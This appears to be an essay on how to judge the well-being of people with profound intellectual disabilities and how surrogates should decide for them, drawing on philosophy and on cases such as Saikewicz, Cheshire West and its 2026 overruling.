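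The choice of list would rarely make a difference to her carers. A new friend adds one point on either list, and goods she can never have do not affect what her carers should do today. The choice matters more when nobody knows what she can achieve, because carers who remove understanding from her list have less reason to look for signs of it. A single list guards against that, as a single list of capabilities does. Whether a low score is a misfortune is a separate question, which depends on whether we should measure her life against the species norm.

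### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a care home takes Paul, who has a severe cognitive disability, to an art gallery every week because aesthetic experience is on a list of what is good for people. He looks at the floor and pulls his carer towards the exit. It is hard to believe that these visits are good for him. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for someone must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. To think otherwise, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in James Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*). Philosophers call this the alienation objection.

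An objective list theorist can answer that Paul is standing near some paintings but not having an aesthetic experience. The same answer works for friendship and play, which also require engagement, but not for knowledge, because a bored pupil can learn the capitals of Europe without caring about them.

Fanciullo reports that many philosophers think Railton's claim is partly true but disagree on how to state it. If a good must attract the person as she is now, a woman who has never been near a swimming pool cannot benefit from swimming until she has tried it. If it need only attract her when she is fully informed, the test again relies on an imaginary adviser who has little in common with Sesha. It seems better to ask what a person could come to like while remaining much the person she is, which her carers can often find out.

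Hybrid theorists accept the objection and build it into the list. They hold that a good benefits a person only if she takes some satisfaction in it. Parfit himself suggested something similar, that what is best for people may be to engage in worthwhile activities and to want strongly to do so. In a simple version, let v be how worthwhile an activity is and s the satisfaction she takes in it, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

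benefit = v × s.

If the gallery has a v of 0.9 and Paul gets no satisfaction from it, the benefit is zero. If music has a v of 0.8 and Sesha's satisfaction is 0.9, the benefit is 0.72.

The simple version gives too little weight to unusual pleasures. If v is zero, a man who delights in flicking a light switch gets no benefit from it, however happy it makes him. A hybrid theorist can fix this by giving all pleasure some value, and more when its object is worthwhile. The man then benefits from his switch, Sesha benefits more from equal pleasure in her parents' company, and Paul still gets nothing from the gallery. The theorist will also need to count suffering as bad in itself, whatever it is about.

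This repaired version suits people with profound disabilities better than a plain list does. It can also help carers choose between options when a count of satisfied preferences may not. If a sedative and a visit from her sister would leave a woman equally content for an afternoon, the visit is better for her on this view. The garden would have benefited Frank only if he had come to enjoy it, but most people who have a garden do. The main danger is that staff will miss faint signs of pleasure, conclude that a person feels none, and stop offering her things she enjoys.

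### Does intellectual disability lower well-being?

An objective list may contain goods that some people can hardly attain, but Campbell and Stramondo resist general claims that disability makes people worse off. Writing in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Medicine* (2016), they argue that most disabilities are neutral in themselves, since no leading theory of well-being counts disability as intrinsically good or bad. This establishes very little, because the dispute is about what disabilities lead to, and those theories don't count poverty as intrinsically bad either.

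Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, deny that we can make simple generalisations about how disability affects well-being. They call disabilities "high-impact traits", which affect what people do, whom they meet and how others treat them, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. People can also reach the same good in different ways, as when a deaf woman who cannot hear a symphony finds beauty in a sunset. Campbell and Stramondo accept that a disabled person chosen at random is probably somewhat worse off than she would have been without the disability.

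James Gould replied in 2020 that intellectual disability always, or almost always, lowers quality of life. His adult son David, who has a moderate disability and does not speak, rides a recumbent tricycle for hundreds of miles each summer and stocks shelves at a food pantry. Gould thinks David has a good life but would have a better one if he could read, plan and say what he feels.

Gould's best argument is that intellectual abilities are useful for almost any purpose. Being tone-deaf is a drawback for a musician but hardly matters to a runner, whereas both need to plan and communicate. He also argues that if intellectual disability did no harm, a pregnant woman would do nothing wrong by drinking so heavily that she caused it in her child. But Campbell and Stramondo do not say that intellectual disability never does harm, and a serious risk of harm is reason enough not to drink. Gould further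 claims that a disability is harmful by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects such definitions because they assume an answer to the question of whether disability is harmful.

The argument about general usefulness shows that intellectual disability nearly always makes a person worse off in some way, but not that it nearly always makes her life worse as a whole. Without the disability, David might have had a career but no close friends. Gould replies that such uncertainty affects comparisons of happiness but not of objective goods, yet friendship is an objective good and is no easier to predict than happiness. "Usually" would be safer than "always", at least for mild and moderate disability, and Campbell and Stramondo could probably accept it.

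A blind man can enjoy music instead of painting, but a person with a profound cognitive disability has few other ways to attain the goods it blocks, such as an understanding of history. McMahan proposes a thought experiment to isolate the effect of the impairment itself. We imagine a person with radically limited cognition and a person with ordinary abilities, each in the best conceivable surroundings for that person, and compare how well they could live. If knowledge and difficult achievement are part of a good life, the first person cannot do as well as the second. Someone who holds that only pleasure matters could avoid this conclusion, but it is correct on most objective lists.

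McMahan compares the best lives open to people, but few people with profound disabilities live anywhere near the best life open to them. In *Narrowed Lives*, Vehmas and Mietola (2021) studied six adults with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities in Finnish group homes. Mietola and a colleague, Sonja Miettinen, spent time with them, followed and joined in the care workers' routines, and kept field notes. The researchers also talked to relatives and analysed policy documents.

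Vehmas and Mietola accept that the impairments set real limits. But they conclude that these lives were narrow mainly because resources were short, care was mechanical and unimaginative, and little effort went into finding out what a good life would be for each person. The phrase "narrow lives" came from a care worker complaining about the service system. Low expectations had even shaped the diagnosis. One of the six, a middle-aged woman they call Ella, could walk. When Vehmas told an experienced doctor about her, the doctor said that if she walked, she did not have profound and multiple disabilities.

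In an interview with Stockholm University Press (2021), the researchers said they were surprised by how much they could understand the participants, and that barriers to communication "did not prevent meaningful reciprocity". This supports the view that these people can have relationships, though it depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the participants. They also began the study convinced that the participants were as valuable as anyone else, and Vehmas had been inspired by Kittay and had visited the centre where Sesha lives. That is no reason to distrust their observations of what staff did or failed to do. But a study of six people, with no comparison group, cannot measure how much of the restriction in the participants' lives came from their care and how much from their impairments. Finding out would require improving the care and seeing how much less restricted their lives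 became.

Gould could accept all these findings. He compares David's life with the one David might have had without a disability, while Vehmas and Mietola compare Ella's life with the one she could have with better care. A group home manager can't give residents a life without disability, but she can find out what Ella enjoys and give her more of it.

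## Deciding for someone else: best interests, substituted judgment and interpreted will

A manager who thinks Ella would enjoy an outing can try it, because a wrong guess about one afternoon does little harm. An operation cannot be tried out first, and the man with the painful hip cannot say whether he wants one, so somebody has to decide for him. Lawyers have developed three standards that this surrogate might follow.

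Under the *best interests* standard, the surrogate asks what would be good for him overall. She weighs the fear and pain of the operation against years of easier movement, and she may give weight to things he has never wanted. An objective list theory fits this standard best, although a hedonist could use the standard too.

Under *substituted judgment*, she asks what he would choose if he could. This applies the informed preference theory to a single decision. It makes most sense for someone like a retired teacher with dementia who always said she would refuse a ventilator, although surrogates often wrongly predict even such patients' choices.

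The newest standard is the *best interpretation of will and preferences*. The surrogate looks at how the man behaves, what he seeks out and whom he trusts, and acts on the most convincing reading of what he wants. This standard relies on the preferences he has, mostly as revealed by his behavior, rather than those he would have if he were better informed.

All three standards may well lead to the same decision about the hip operation. They are more likely to lead to different decisions when a treatment is harsh and its benefit is small.

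### What would Joseph Saikewicz have chosen?

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied substituted judgment to a man who had no earlier wishes to consult. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had a profound disability and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He was physically strong and used gestures and grunts to show what he wanted, but he could not tell anyone whether he was in pain. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed an acute leukaemia, which they regarded as invariably fatal. Officials traced two sisters, who preferred not to be involved.

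Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably lasting between 2 and 13 months. On average, that is between 0.6 months (0.3 × 2) and 5.2 months (0.4 × 13) of remission. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain. The drugs would cause anaemia and perhaps severe nausea, and he might need a drip for 12 or 24 hours a day for up to five days. His doctors expected to have to restrain him, because he would not understand the drip and was strong enough to pull it out.

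The probate judge appointed a guardian ad litem to represent Saikewicz's interests in the case. The guardian advised against chemotherapy, while accepting that most patients choose it. The judge agreed in May, and a higher court upheld the decision in July. Saikewicz died of pneumonia that September, without pain, and the higher court published its reasons the following year.

The court reasoned that Saikewicz must have the same right as a competent patient to refuse a painful treatment that can only delay death, and that somebody has to exercise it for him. The decision should be the one he would make if he were competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". This qualification let the judges give less weight to what most patients choose, because other patients know why they are in pain and hope makes it easier to bear. The court thought a fair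 comparison would mean asking how many people would agree to treatment if they knew only that they would be taken somewhere strange, hurt and possibly tied down, for a benefit they could not understand.

That is a humane way to think about Saikewicz, but it does not show what he would have chosen. A competent Saikewicz would understand the drip, so he would not suffer the bewilderment that counted most heavily against treatment. We therefore have to imagine a competent man choosing for the incompetent man he is about to become. This imagined man resembles Railton's informed adviser and has the same defect, because nothing about the real Saikewicz determines whether the imagined one would be a gambler or would want every week of life he could get.

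In 1981, New York's highest court refused to ask what John Storar would want if he were competent. Storar was 52 and had a profound disability and terminal bladder cancer, and his mother wanted doctors to stop his blood transfusions. An expert witness compared the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The court ruled that the doctors should have been allowed to continue the transfusions.

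In 1816 an English court used substituted judgment to approve a gift from the estate of a "lunatic" called Hinde. Lawyers distinguished lunacy from "idiocy", as *Tipping the Scales* (1999) notes, and used "idiot" for someone who had lacked capacity from birth. A judge could at least consider what a lunatic had been like before losing capacity. In 1969 a Kentucky court extended the doctrine to a man with an intellectual disability whose brother needed a kidney. The judges found that the transplant would benefit both brothers, and presumed from this that the donor would agree if he were competent. Because they based his presumed choice on the benefit, it added only an appearance of consent.

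Much the same happened in Saikewicz's case. The guardian ad litem had concluded that not treating him "would be in his best interests", and the court reached the same result from the same facts. The court admitted that it might have to rely more on "objective criteria" for Saikewicz than for Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose father had known her well before she lost consciousness. Its example was the "supposed inability" of people with profound disabilities to fear death, which is an uncertain generalisation about a group rather than something anyone had learned about Saikewicz himself.

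The standard judges say they are using matters because other people can check a claim about someone's interests. On appeal, the officials who had brought the case cited studies that cast doubt on whether chemotherapy works less well after 60. The court set these aside because the probate judge had not seen them. The studies bear directly on whether treatment would have been good for Saikewicz, but it is much less clear how they could show that a judge had misread his choice.

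The higher court also interpreted one of the probate judge's reasons very generously. He had counted against treatment the quality of life possible for Saikewicz "even if the treatment does bring about remission". The court firmly rejected any suggestion that a disabled man's life was worth less, and took the phrase to mean the pain and disorientation of chemotherapy. It was right to reject that suggestion, but the phrase more naturally refers to Saikewicz's life after chemotherapy had worked. A judge who imagines what a man would choose can easily let a low opinion of that man's life influence the decision without saying so.

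Massachusetts has kept the doctrine of substituted judgment, which its highest court restated in *Guardianship of Doe* in 1992. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a judge there may not authorise extraordinary treatment merely because it is in the person's best interests. The Committee for Public Counsel Services (2015) also published a brief about resuscitating Donald, a man with incurable illnesses and no known family, who had never been able to express a preference. The brief raises the question of whether his best interests should count after all, and it is hard to see what else could count.

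### Article 12 and the rejection of best interests

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' interpretation of the article, distinguishes mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights. A man who cannot understand a lease has little mental capacity to decide whether to sign it, but the committee thinks he should keep the legal capacity to be a tenant and have help in using it.

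States must therefore replace guardians, who decide for people, with supporters, who help them decide. If nobody can determine, "after significant efforts", what an adult wants, decisions must follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. The committee keeps the best-interests standard only for children. The original text listed three features of the systems the committee wants to abolish, joined by "and". A correction from the United Nations (2018) changed this to "or", so the committee now rejects any system that decides by best interests, even if it lacks the other two features. The committee has not relaxed its position since. The International Disability Alliance (2025) records it telling North Korea to abolish guardianship and every form of substituted decision-making.

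Much can be said for this. Guardianship has often silenced people who could have decided with some help, and the committee insists on support even for someone like Sesha, whose communication only a few people understand. But the committee also says that states must not let substitute decision-makers consent to medical treatment. Read literally, this would prevent anyone from authorising an operation on the man's hip, since he cannot consent to it himself.

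A defender could answer that his cries express a wish for the pain to stop, and that a supporter who arranges surgery is carrying out that wish. This is a fair reading of his cries, but it does not settle whether he should have surgery, stronger painkillers or a wheelchair. The supporter can choose among these only by judging which would be best for him. With a man whose likes and dislikes nobody has managed to discover, a supporter has even less to interpret.

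In *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, Skowron (2019) quotes Mary Donnelly's complaint that this standard "forgoes epistemic humility" by assuming knowledge that nobody has. He also reports Adrian Ward's warning, three years before the General Comment, that a supporter's own views could end up "masquerading as the supported decision of the adult".

Skowron answers that "best" need not mean "true". The phrase originated in a submission from a Canadian disability organisation, which claimed only that some interpretations are better than others. He adds that interpreting people changes them. If you ask a friend what he wants for dinner, he may not know until you mention fish, and it would be wrong to say you uncovered a desire he had all along. A controlling carer can also change what someone wants, by asking "are you really sure?" only when that person tries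 to do something independently. We should therefore judge the process of interpretation by how it treats the person as well as by its accuracy, and Skowron would use the Convention's rights to do so.

He is right about the carer, whose questions might produce an accurate report of a woman's diminished wishes. His answer helps less when someone gives a supporter almost nothing to interpret. The Convention's rights to health, family life and a place in the community can still guide the supporter, but only as things any human being should have. At that point the standard comes close to an objective list, or to Nussbaum's list of capabilities, and it would be more honest to admit that the supporter is no longer interpreting anyone's will.

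### The test in England and Wales

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, keeps the best interests standard but restricts how people may use it. A decision-maker may not rely merely on someone's age, appearance or condition, and must help the person take part as far as reasonably possible. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, consider the beliefs and values that would probably influence the person if they had capacity, and, where practicable, consult the people who care for them.

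The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe best interests as an objective test, not substituted judgment. What the person would have chosen is still one consideration among others, which seems right. It can count heavily for the retired teacher and hardly at all for Saikewicz, and nobody has to pretend that he had an unexpressed view about chemotherapy.

Sesha's medicine shows the Act's advantage over the UN committee's approach. If she pushes it away, the most natural interpretation is that she doesn't want it. Carers following the Act could still give it to her, because a seizure would be worse for her than a bitter taste. But they would have to take her dislike seriously, perhaps by asking a pharmacist for a version that tastes better.

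According to the notes, the Act gives none of these considerations more weight than another. This is its weakness, because a judge can accept that a woman sincerely wishes to stay at home and still override her wish for reasons of tidiness or safety that most adults would ignore in their own lives. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended giving particular weight to the person's wishes and feelings. That would be an improvement, at least where the person can form a wish about the matter and following it would not seriously harm them.

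Funding may limit a person's options more than the legal standard does. In its *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the mental health charity Mind gives the example of Suzanne, whose mother disagrees with the local authority about whether Suzanne should move into supported accommodation. The Court of Protection must consider Suzanne's wishes, but it can choose only between options that the authority or the health service will pay for. If neither will pay for care at home, the court cannot order it, even if she clearly wants to stay there.

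### A vote cast by someone else

Nussbaum would extend surrogate decision-making beyond treatment and housing to voting. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* she argues that equal respect requires an equal right to vote and to serve on juries. Khorasanee and Carter, in *Supported Voting*, describe the groups she distinguishes. Some people could vote if officials adapted the voting process. Others hold a political view that only a few trusted people can understand, and one of these people could vote for them. Others, including Sesha, cannot form or communicate a political view. Nussbaum would have a guardian vote on their behalf and in their interests; otherwise, she writes, they "do not count."

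The first two proposals correct a plain injustice. In *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote*, Anderson (2012) notes that many voting laws rely on very broad categories, such as everyone under guardianship. Such a law could exclude someone like Jamie Bérubé, who as a teenager had already spent years discussing with his father whether it is right to eat animals.

Michael Bérubé wrote on Crooked Timber that many people object to surrogate voting but that he does not. He connected it with the political philosopher Michael Walzer's view that "one citizen/one vote" is the foundation for distributing everything else. A guardian who votes on Sesha's behalf takes nothing away from her, since she was never going to vote. Bérubé's question about doughnuts is harder, because a guardian who locks the kitchen takes away a choice that the person was able to make.

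Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, argue against surrogate voting, first because dignity alone cannot entail a right to vote. Denying the vote to 12-year-olds, for example, does not insult their dignity. They also argue that a guardian who votes for Sesha has not helped her to vote, because casting a vote means making a decision. Similarly, if I move your arm, I have not helped you to move it unless you direct or authorise the movement. Nussbaum had already argued that any reason for excluding such citizens would also exclude voters who know nothing about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan answer that ignorant voters vote badly, whereas these citizens cannot vote at all. A right to vote also includes the right to vote foolishly, which no responsible guardian could exercise for Sesha.

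The problem is clearer with jury service, since jurors must set their own interests aside. Nussbaum accepts that the guardian would use her own judgment and that there would be no point in bringing the disabled person into the jury room, but she thinks it matters that the person's name is in the pool. Wasserman and McMahan ask what would happen if a guardian were called both for herself and as a surrogate. She might vote to acquit in one role and to convict in the other.

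Khorasanee and Carter add that appealing to "her interests" does not determine which party a guardian should vote for. One guardian might vote for higher spending on disability services, another for tax cuts that she expects to enlarge the whole economy, and a third might like the spending plans but distrust the party that proposes them. Each guardian would probably vote the same way on her own behalf, and so would in effect have two votes.

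Nussbaum's critics agree that Sesha's interests deserve representation, so that claim alone would not answer them. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Wasserman and McMahan discuss, would have trustees represent people who cannot assess their own interests, but they openly describe this as exclusion from the right to vote. That description is more accurate than Nussbaum's. Nussbaum also thought trustees in Rawls's contract would demote the people they spoke for, so it is odd that she regards a trustee at the polling station as a mark of equality.

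### Working out a person's good together

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers, who also proposed the trust theory of justice, suggest that a person's idea of what is good for her can be her own even if someone else helps her form it. In a 2007 article that Khorasanee and Carter quote, they describe a collaborator who attends to the person's expressions, assembles them into "an account of ongoing preferences", and works out how to put that account into practice. In later work they compare the collaborator to an artificial leg, which does some of what a leg does without anyone mistaking it for a real one. The collaborator's reasoning is supposed to do part of the disabled person's thinking without replacing that person's ideas.

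Take Dee, who calms down when she hears music and becomes distressed in vehicles. Suppose she also spends most evenings beside the same housemate. A collaborator might conclude that Dee values a settled life among familiar people, and advise against a move that would separate her from her friend. This conclusion draws on Dee's behaviour, but the collaborator chose to interpret that behaviour as valuing a "settled" life. Someone else might conclude from the same evenings that Dee is timid and needs encouragement to travel.

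Francis and Silvers try to prevent this by requiring that the person be "the sole inspiration" for the idea. Wasserman and McMahan reply that the tailor makes the suit, however closely it fits the wearer. Khorasanee and Carter point out that the customer chooses the cloth and the buttons. They want a trained aide to build political preferences with the person in the same way, explaining the issues where this helps and asking about the person's answers. They concede that some people could not respond even to prompts, and that a guardian of the kind Nussbaum describes may be appropriate for them.

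The customer who chooses the cloth is a good model for Jamie but a poor one for Sesha. An account of Sesha's good could still be accurate and useful without being her own work, just as a suit can fit someone who had no part in designing it, and her discomfort would show where the account is wrong. If it predicts that she will be happier with music at breakfast, her carers can find out by playing some. They have no such test for a prediction about which party she would support, so Francis and Silvers's method is much better suited to planning her days than to deciding how she would vote.

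The danger is that the helper's own tastes will shape the account. Khorasanee and Carter propose that the aide should not be the person's carer, that aides keep notes and video recordings, and, where money allows, that several aides work separately and then vote on what the person would want. Suppose three aides must judge which of two homes a woman would like better, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

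0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The improvement depends on that independence. Under Khorasanee and Carter's scheme, the person's carers and family would brief every aide beforehand. If the family wrongly believes that she hates crowds, all three aides may agree because they started from the same mistake. At least one of them should meet her before hearing what anyone else thinks.

An agency could also compare helpers' accounts of what their clients want. If one helper reports that nearly all of their clients value quiet evenings, and another reports that nearly all of theirs long for outings, the agency should check how it assigned the clients. If it assigned them at random, the differences probably come from the helpers rather than the clients.

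## A test in law: can contentment count as consent to confinement?

When an agency compares accounts from its own helpers, the check is internal. UK law requires an outside check when carers confine someone who cannot decide for herself where to live. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court held that the person's contentment made no difference. Since June 2026, however, her apparent contentment can count as consent, and the outside check is then not required.

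Both decisions interpret Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to deprive people of their liberty only for listed reasons and by a legal procedure, and lets them challenge their detention in court. The European Court of Human Rights finds a deprivation of liberty only if a person is confined to a particular place for more than a negligible time and has not validly consented, and the state is responsible.

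Article 5 became important for disabled people in Britain through the case of HL, an autistic man with a profound disability. In 1997 he became agitated at his day centre and arrived at a hospital sedated and compliant. Staff admitted him without formal procedure, but would have stopped him if he had tried to leave. The House of Lords held that the hospital had not detained him, but in 2004 the Strasbourg court disagreed. Parliament then created the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards for hospitals and care homes. Independent assessors decide whether a resident lacks the capacity to decide about living there, and whether confinement is in her best interests. She can challenge the result in the Court of Protection, which must authorise confinement in other settings, such as supported living.

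### A gilded cage

The three people in the UK Supreme Court case *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council and another* (2014) all lacked the capacity to decide where to live. Two were sisters, known as MIG and MEG, whom the authorities had removed from a family that neglected and ill-treated them. MIG, who was 18 at the main hearing and had a moderate to severe learning disability, lived with a foster mother, whom she regarded as her "mummy", and spent much of her time listening to music. She had never tried to leave the house alone, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had. MEG, who was 17 and had a milder disability, lived in a small NHS home, where she took tranquillisers and staff sometimes restrained her. She showed no wish to go out alone, though she wished she still lived with a former foster carer.

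The third person, P, was a man of 38 with Down's syndrome and cerebral palsy. He shared a bungalow near his family's home with two other residents. He had 98 hours a week of one-to-one support, which allowed him to go to a club, the pub and the shops. He tended to pull at his continence pads and put pieces in his mouth. Staff dressed him in a one-piece undergarment to prevent this, and sometimes had to restrain him and put their fingers in his mouth.

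The Court of Appeal had found no deprivation of liberty in any of the three cases. It compared P's life with the lives of other people with his disabilities, and concluded that the disabilities were what restricted him. Lady Hale rejected this comparison. She reasoned that disabled people have the same human rights as everyone else, so a deprivation of liberty must mean the same for them. She wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and that she would lose her own liberty if she had to live in a particular place under constant supervision and could not move away, however pleasant the place was.

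Her "acid test" was whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. It did not matter whether the person complied, how normal the home was or how kind the carers' purpose was. Four of the seven justices held that all three people had been deprived of their liberty. The other three disagreed about the sisters, partly because they did not want to stretch "deprived of liberty" beyond its ordinary meaning.

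Lady Hale found the sisters' contentment the hardest part of the case. The European Court of Human Rights had once accepted that a Latvian man without legal capacity had "tacitly agreed" to stay in a care home. Lady Hale distinguished his case because he had understood enough to object to an earlier placement, whereas MIG and MEG could probably not express a view either way. This is hard to believe of MEG, who knew very well whom she wanted to live with. Lord Neuberger gave a better reason. If a lack of objection took people outside Article 5, then no conditions, however confining, could count as depriving someone of her liberty if she was unable to object.

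This did not require anyone to release the sisters or P, because a deprivation of liberty is lawful if it is properly authorised. Lady Hale thought these placements were probably as good as the authorities could make them. The three did gain "a periodic independent check".

### The reversal

Northern Ireland's Minister of Health later proposed a new code of practice under which a person who lacked capacity could still validly consent to her living arrangements by expressing her wishes and feelings, provided that she did more than acquiesce. Ministers in Northern Ireland have no power to act against the Convention, so the Attorney General there asked the Supreme Court whether the code would breach Article 5. She did not think the court needed to revisit the acid test, but the court did so at the invitation of the British health secretary.

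On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. They included Lord Hodge, who had dissented in that case in 2014. According to the court's summary, judges must now weigh all the circumstances, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them. In borderline cases they should ask how close the situation is to imprisonment in a cell. An ordinary home, a caring purpose, a lack of objection and limits that result from the person's own condition all count against finding a deprivation of liberty.

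The justices also separated consent from capacity. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. To give valid consent under Article 5, she needs only to be aware enough of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about this, nobody may infer that she consents.

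*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) quotes the justices' main arguments. One, based on respect, is that a person may misunderstand many things and still know whether she is broadly happy where she lives, and that her view on something so basic deserves weight. They thought it would be arbitrary to ignore everyone's view because some people cannot express one. They also thought that the acid test had led to unjust costs and intrusive assessments, and that people in care had other protections, such as external reviews. They understood why the earlier majority wanted regular checks but did not think this justified widening the definition of a deprivation of liberty.

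The argument about respect is a good one, because under the acid test a woman who loved her home and a woman who hated hers were in the same legal position until somebody assessed their best interests. But the justices' treatment of MEG shows how easily their test can be met. They concluded that she had been happy enough in the NHS home to give valid consent, and that neither her outbursts nor her tranquillisers undermined this. Yet according to the facts recorded in 2014, she wished she were living with someone else. A person can be content with a place and still prefer another, and her contentment may be an adaptive preference, formed because the other place was not available.

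### How far the theories fit

*Cheshire West* resembles Nussbaum's view because the majority thought everyone was due the same guarantee, whether or not they were content. Lord Kerr wrote that liberty does not depend on "one's disposition to exploit one's freedom", which is close to the distinction between a capability and a functioning. MIG may stay in with her music even if she is allowed to leave, but without that permission she lacks the capability to leave. Lord Kerr also compared the sisters with non-disabled teenagers of their age, much as Nussbaum applies one human standard to all. The Court of Appeal compared P with other people with his disabilities, which was closer to McMahan's proposal to measure people by their own potential.

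The 2026 ruling is closer to a preference theory, because what a person shows she wants will usually decide whether she has consented. Only her actual preferences count, so nobody has to work out what she would want if she understood her situation better.

*Cheshire West* only loosely resembles the capabilities approach, and the 2026 ruling only loosely resembles preference satisfaction. Nussbaum's list guarantees real opportunities, whereas *Cheshire West* guaranteed a procedure, and MIG was no freer to leave afterwards. In 2026 the justices gave weight to the purpose of the restrictions and the normality of the home, which are not preferences, and they did not hold that contentment makes a life go well. English judges still decide where a person should live according to her best interests. In both cases the court was interpreting a treaty, and in 2026 it said that Strasbourg should take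 the lead on what the treaty means. Someone who believes that only satisfied preferences matter could still regret the 2026 ruling, because an independent assessor might discover that a resident would rather live elsewhere.

### What counts as consent or objection

The Court of Protection decided the first reported case under the new test, *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, in July 2026. This P was a woman in her twenties with a learning disability and limited speech. Her supported-living home had locked outer doors, door sensors and window restrictors, and she could go out only with a member of staff. At different times she had said she wanted to live with her parents, her grandmother or her advocate. Her grandmother, who had looked after her for many years, said she could tell which answers P meant. Judge Owens was not persuaded and thought the grandmother's love for P had perhaps influenced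 her interpretation.

The judge found P's wishes "muddled" and would not infer consent from them. Reeds' *The First Reported Judgment After the Supreme Court’s Decision in AGNI*, from the law firm that acted for the grandmother, reports that the judge concluded P was deprived of her liberty. P's inconsistency also weakened the grandmother's case on P's best interests, because the judge could not give special weight to a wish that P had not expressed consistently. P's unclear answers therefore preserved her safeguards but gave her less influence over where she lived. The result seems right at least on the safeguards, since doubt about what someone wants is a reason to keep reviewing their situation.

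In September, Judge Burrows reached the opposite conclusion in the Court of Protection's *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026). AR was a 25-year-old autistic man with a moderate to severe learning disability. The case note *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* lists the restrictions on him, including one-to-one support day and night, two staff for every outing, locked doors and a locked garden gate. His parents said he wanted to go home, and the judge accepted that he would like to spend time with them, probably including time at their house.

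Even so, he held that AR was not confined. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), whose title is lawyers' shorthand for the Supreme Court's ruling, he reasoned that AR's condition would always require close supervision and that AR would never be free to leave anywhere he could safely live. Lady Hale had rejected a very similar argument by the Court of Appeal about the first P. Judge Burrows, who had been a barrister on the disabled people's side in *Cheshire West*, applied the new ruling without much enthusiasm. He warned that comparing homes with prison cells could make a highly restrictive home look free because it has no bars on the windows. By the end of October, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty*, the case was on its way directly to the Court of Appeal.

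Judges have found objections easier to recognise. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) reports that Judge Hilder said a woman known as BW was "objecting as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". The judge called BW's situation an example of why the state must provide safeguards. This standard is sensible because it measures an objection against what the person is able to do. A woman who cannot speak or walk may be protesting as hard as she can by turning her face to the wall whenever a carer comes in.

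Some people fall between these cases because they are settled on most days and protest on others. In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026), Judge Tindal arranges the decisions since June on a spectrum, with MIG, who was happy in her foster home, at one end and a teenager who strongly objected to a secure unit at the other. He puts AR near the middle because AR neither clearly objected nor clearly consented. His own case concerned TW, a care home resident who had objected repeatedly. An experienced assessor who had been unable to engage with her concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. A social worker's evidence then showed that the assessor had not had all the relevant information, and the council, which had been expected to rely on the assessment, took a neutral position.

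### Who would notice a mistake?

TW had a lawyer and a hearing already under way, so someone could notice. Many other people will now have neither. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* reports that the three charities that intervened in the Supreme Court, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". In Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026), Celia Kitzinger, who observes the court's hearings, writes that when a judge finds no deprivation of liberty, people lose independent assessments, a representative, and the right to a review and a challenge. Charities think this could affect hundreds of thousands of people. Kitzinger had watched 18 hearings in which the parties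 disagreed about whether the new test was met, and none had led to a published judgment. In many others the parties agreed that there was no deprivation of liberty, and the judge hardly discussed it.

The government expects far fewer authorisations in the long run. Two weeks after the ruling, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) warned staff in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* that compliance is not automatically consent. It told them to look for attempts to leave, refusals of care and sedation that might hide an objection, and to refer any case they are unsure about.

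Referring doubtful cases is good advice, but it cannot help unhappy residents whose carers are sure they are content. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people live in homes they may not leave, and that 900 are content and 100 are not. If staff recognise 70 of the unhappy residents and never mistake a contented person for an unhappy one, they will class 930 people as content, including 30 who are unhappy. Staff will not refer those 30 because they have no doubts about them. An assessor who visited all 930 and made no mistakes would find them, at an average of one in every 31 visits. People can reasonably disagree about whether those visits are worth making.

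Frank, who screamed when staff tried to move him off his ward, shows another difficulty. If he understands enough about where he lives, his calm on the ward could count as consent, while his screaming at the new house would count as an objection. The house might then need authorisation even though the ward did not, although a judge would also have to consider that the ward is much more like a prison. Someone should scrutinise a move he resists, but he needed an independent visitor just as much during the decades when he was quiet, to ask why he had never seen anywhere else.

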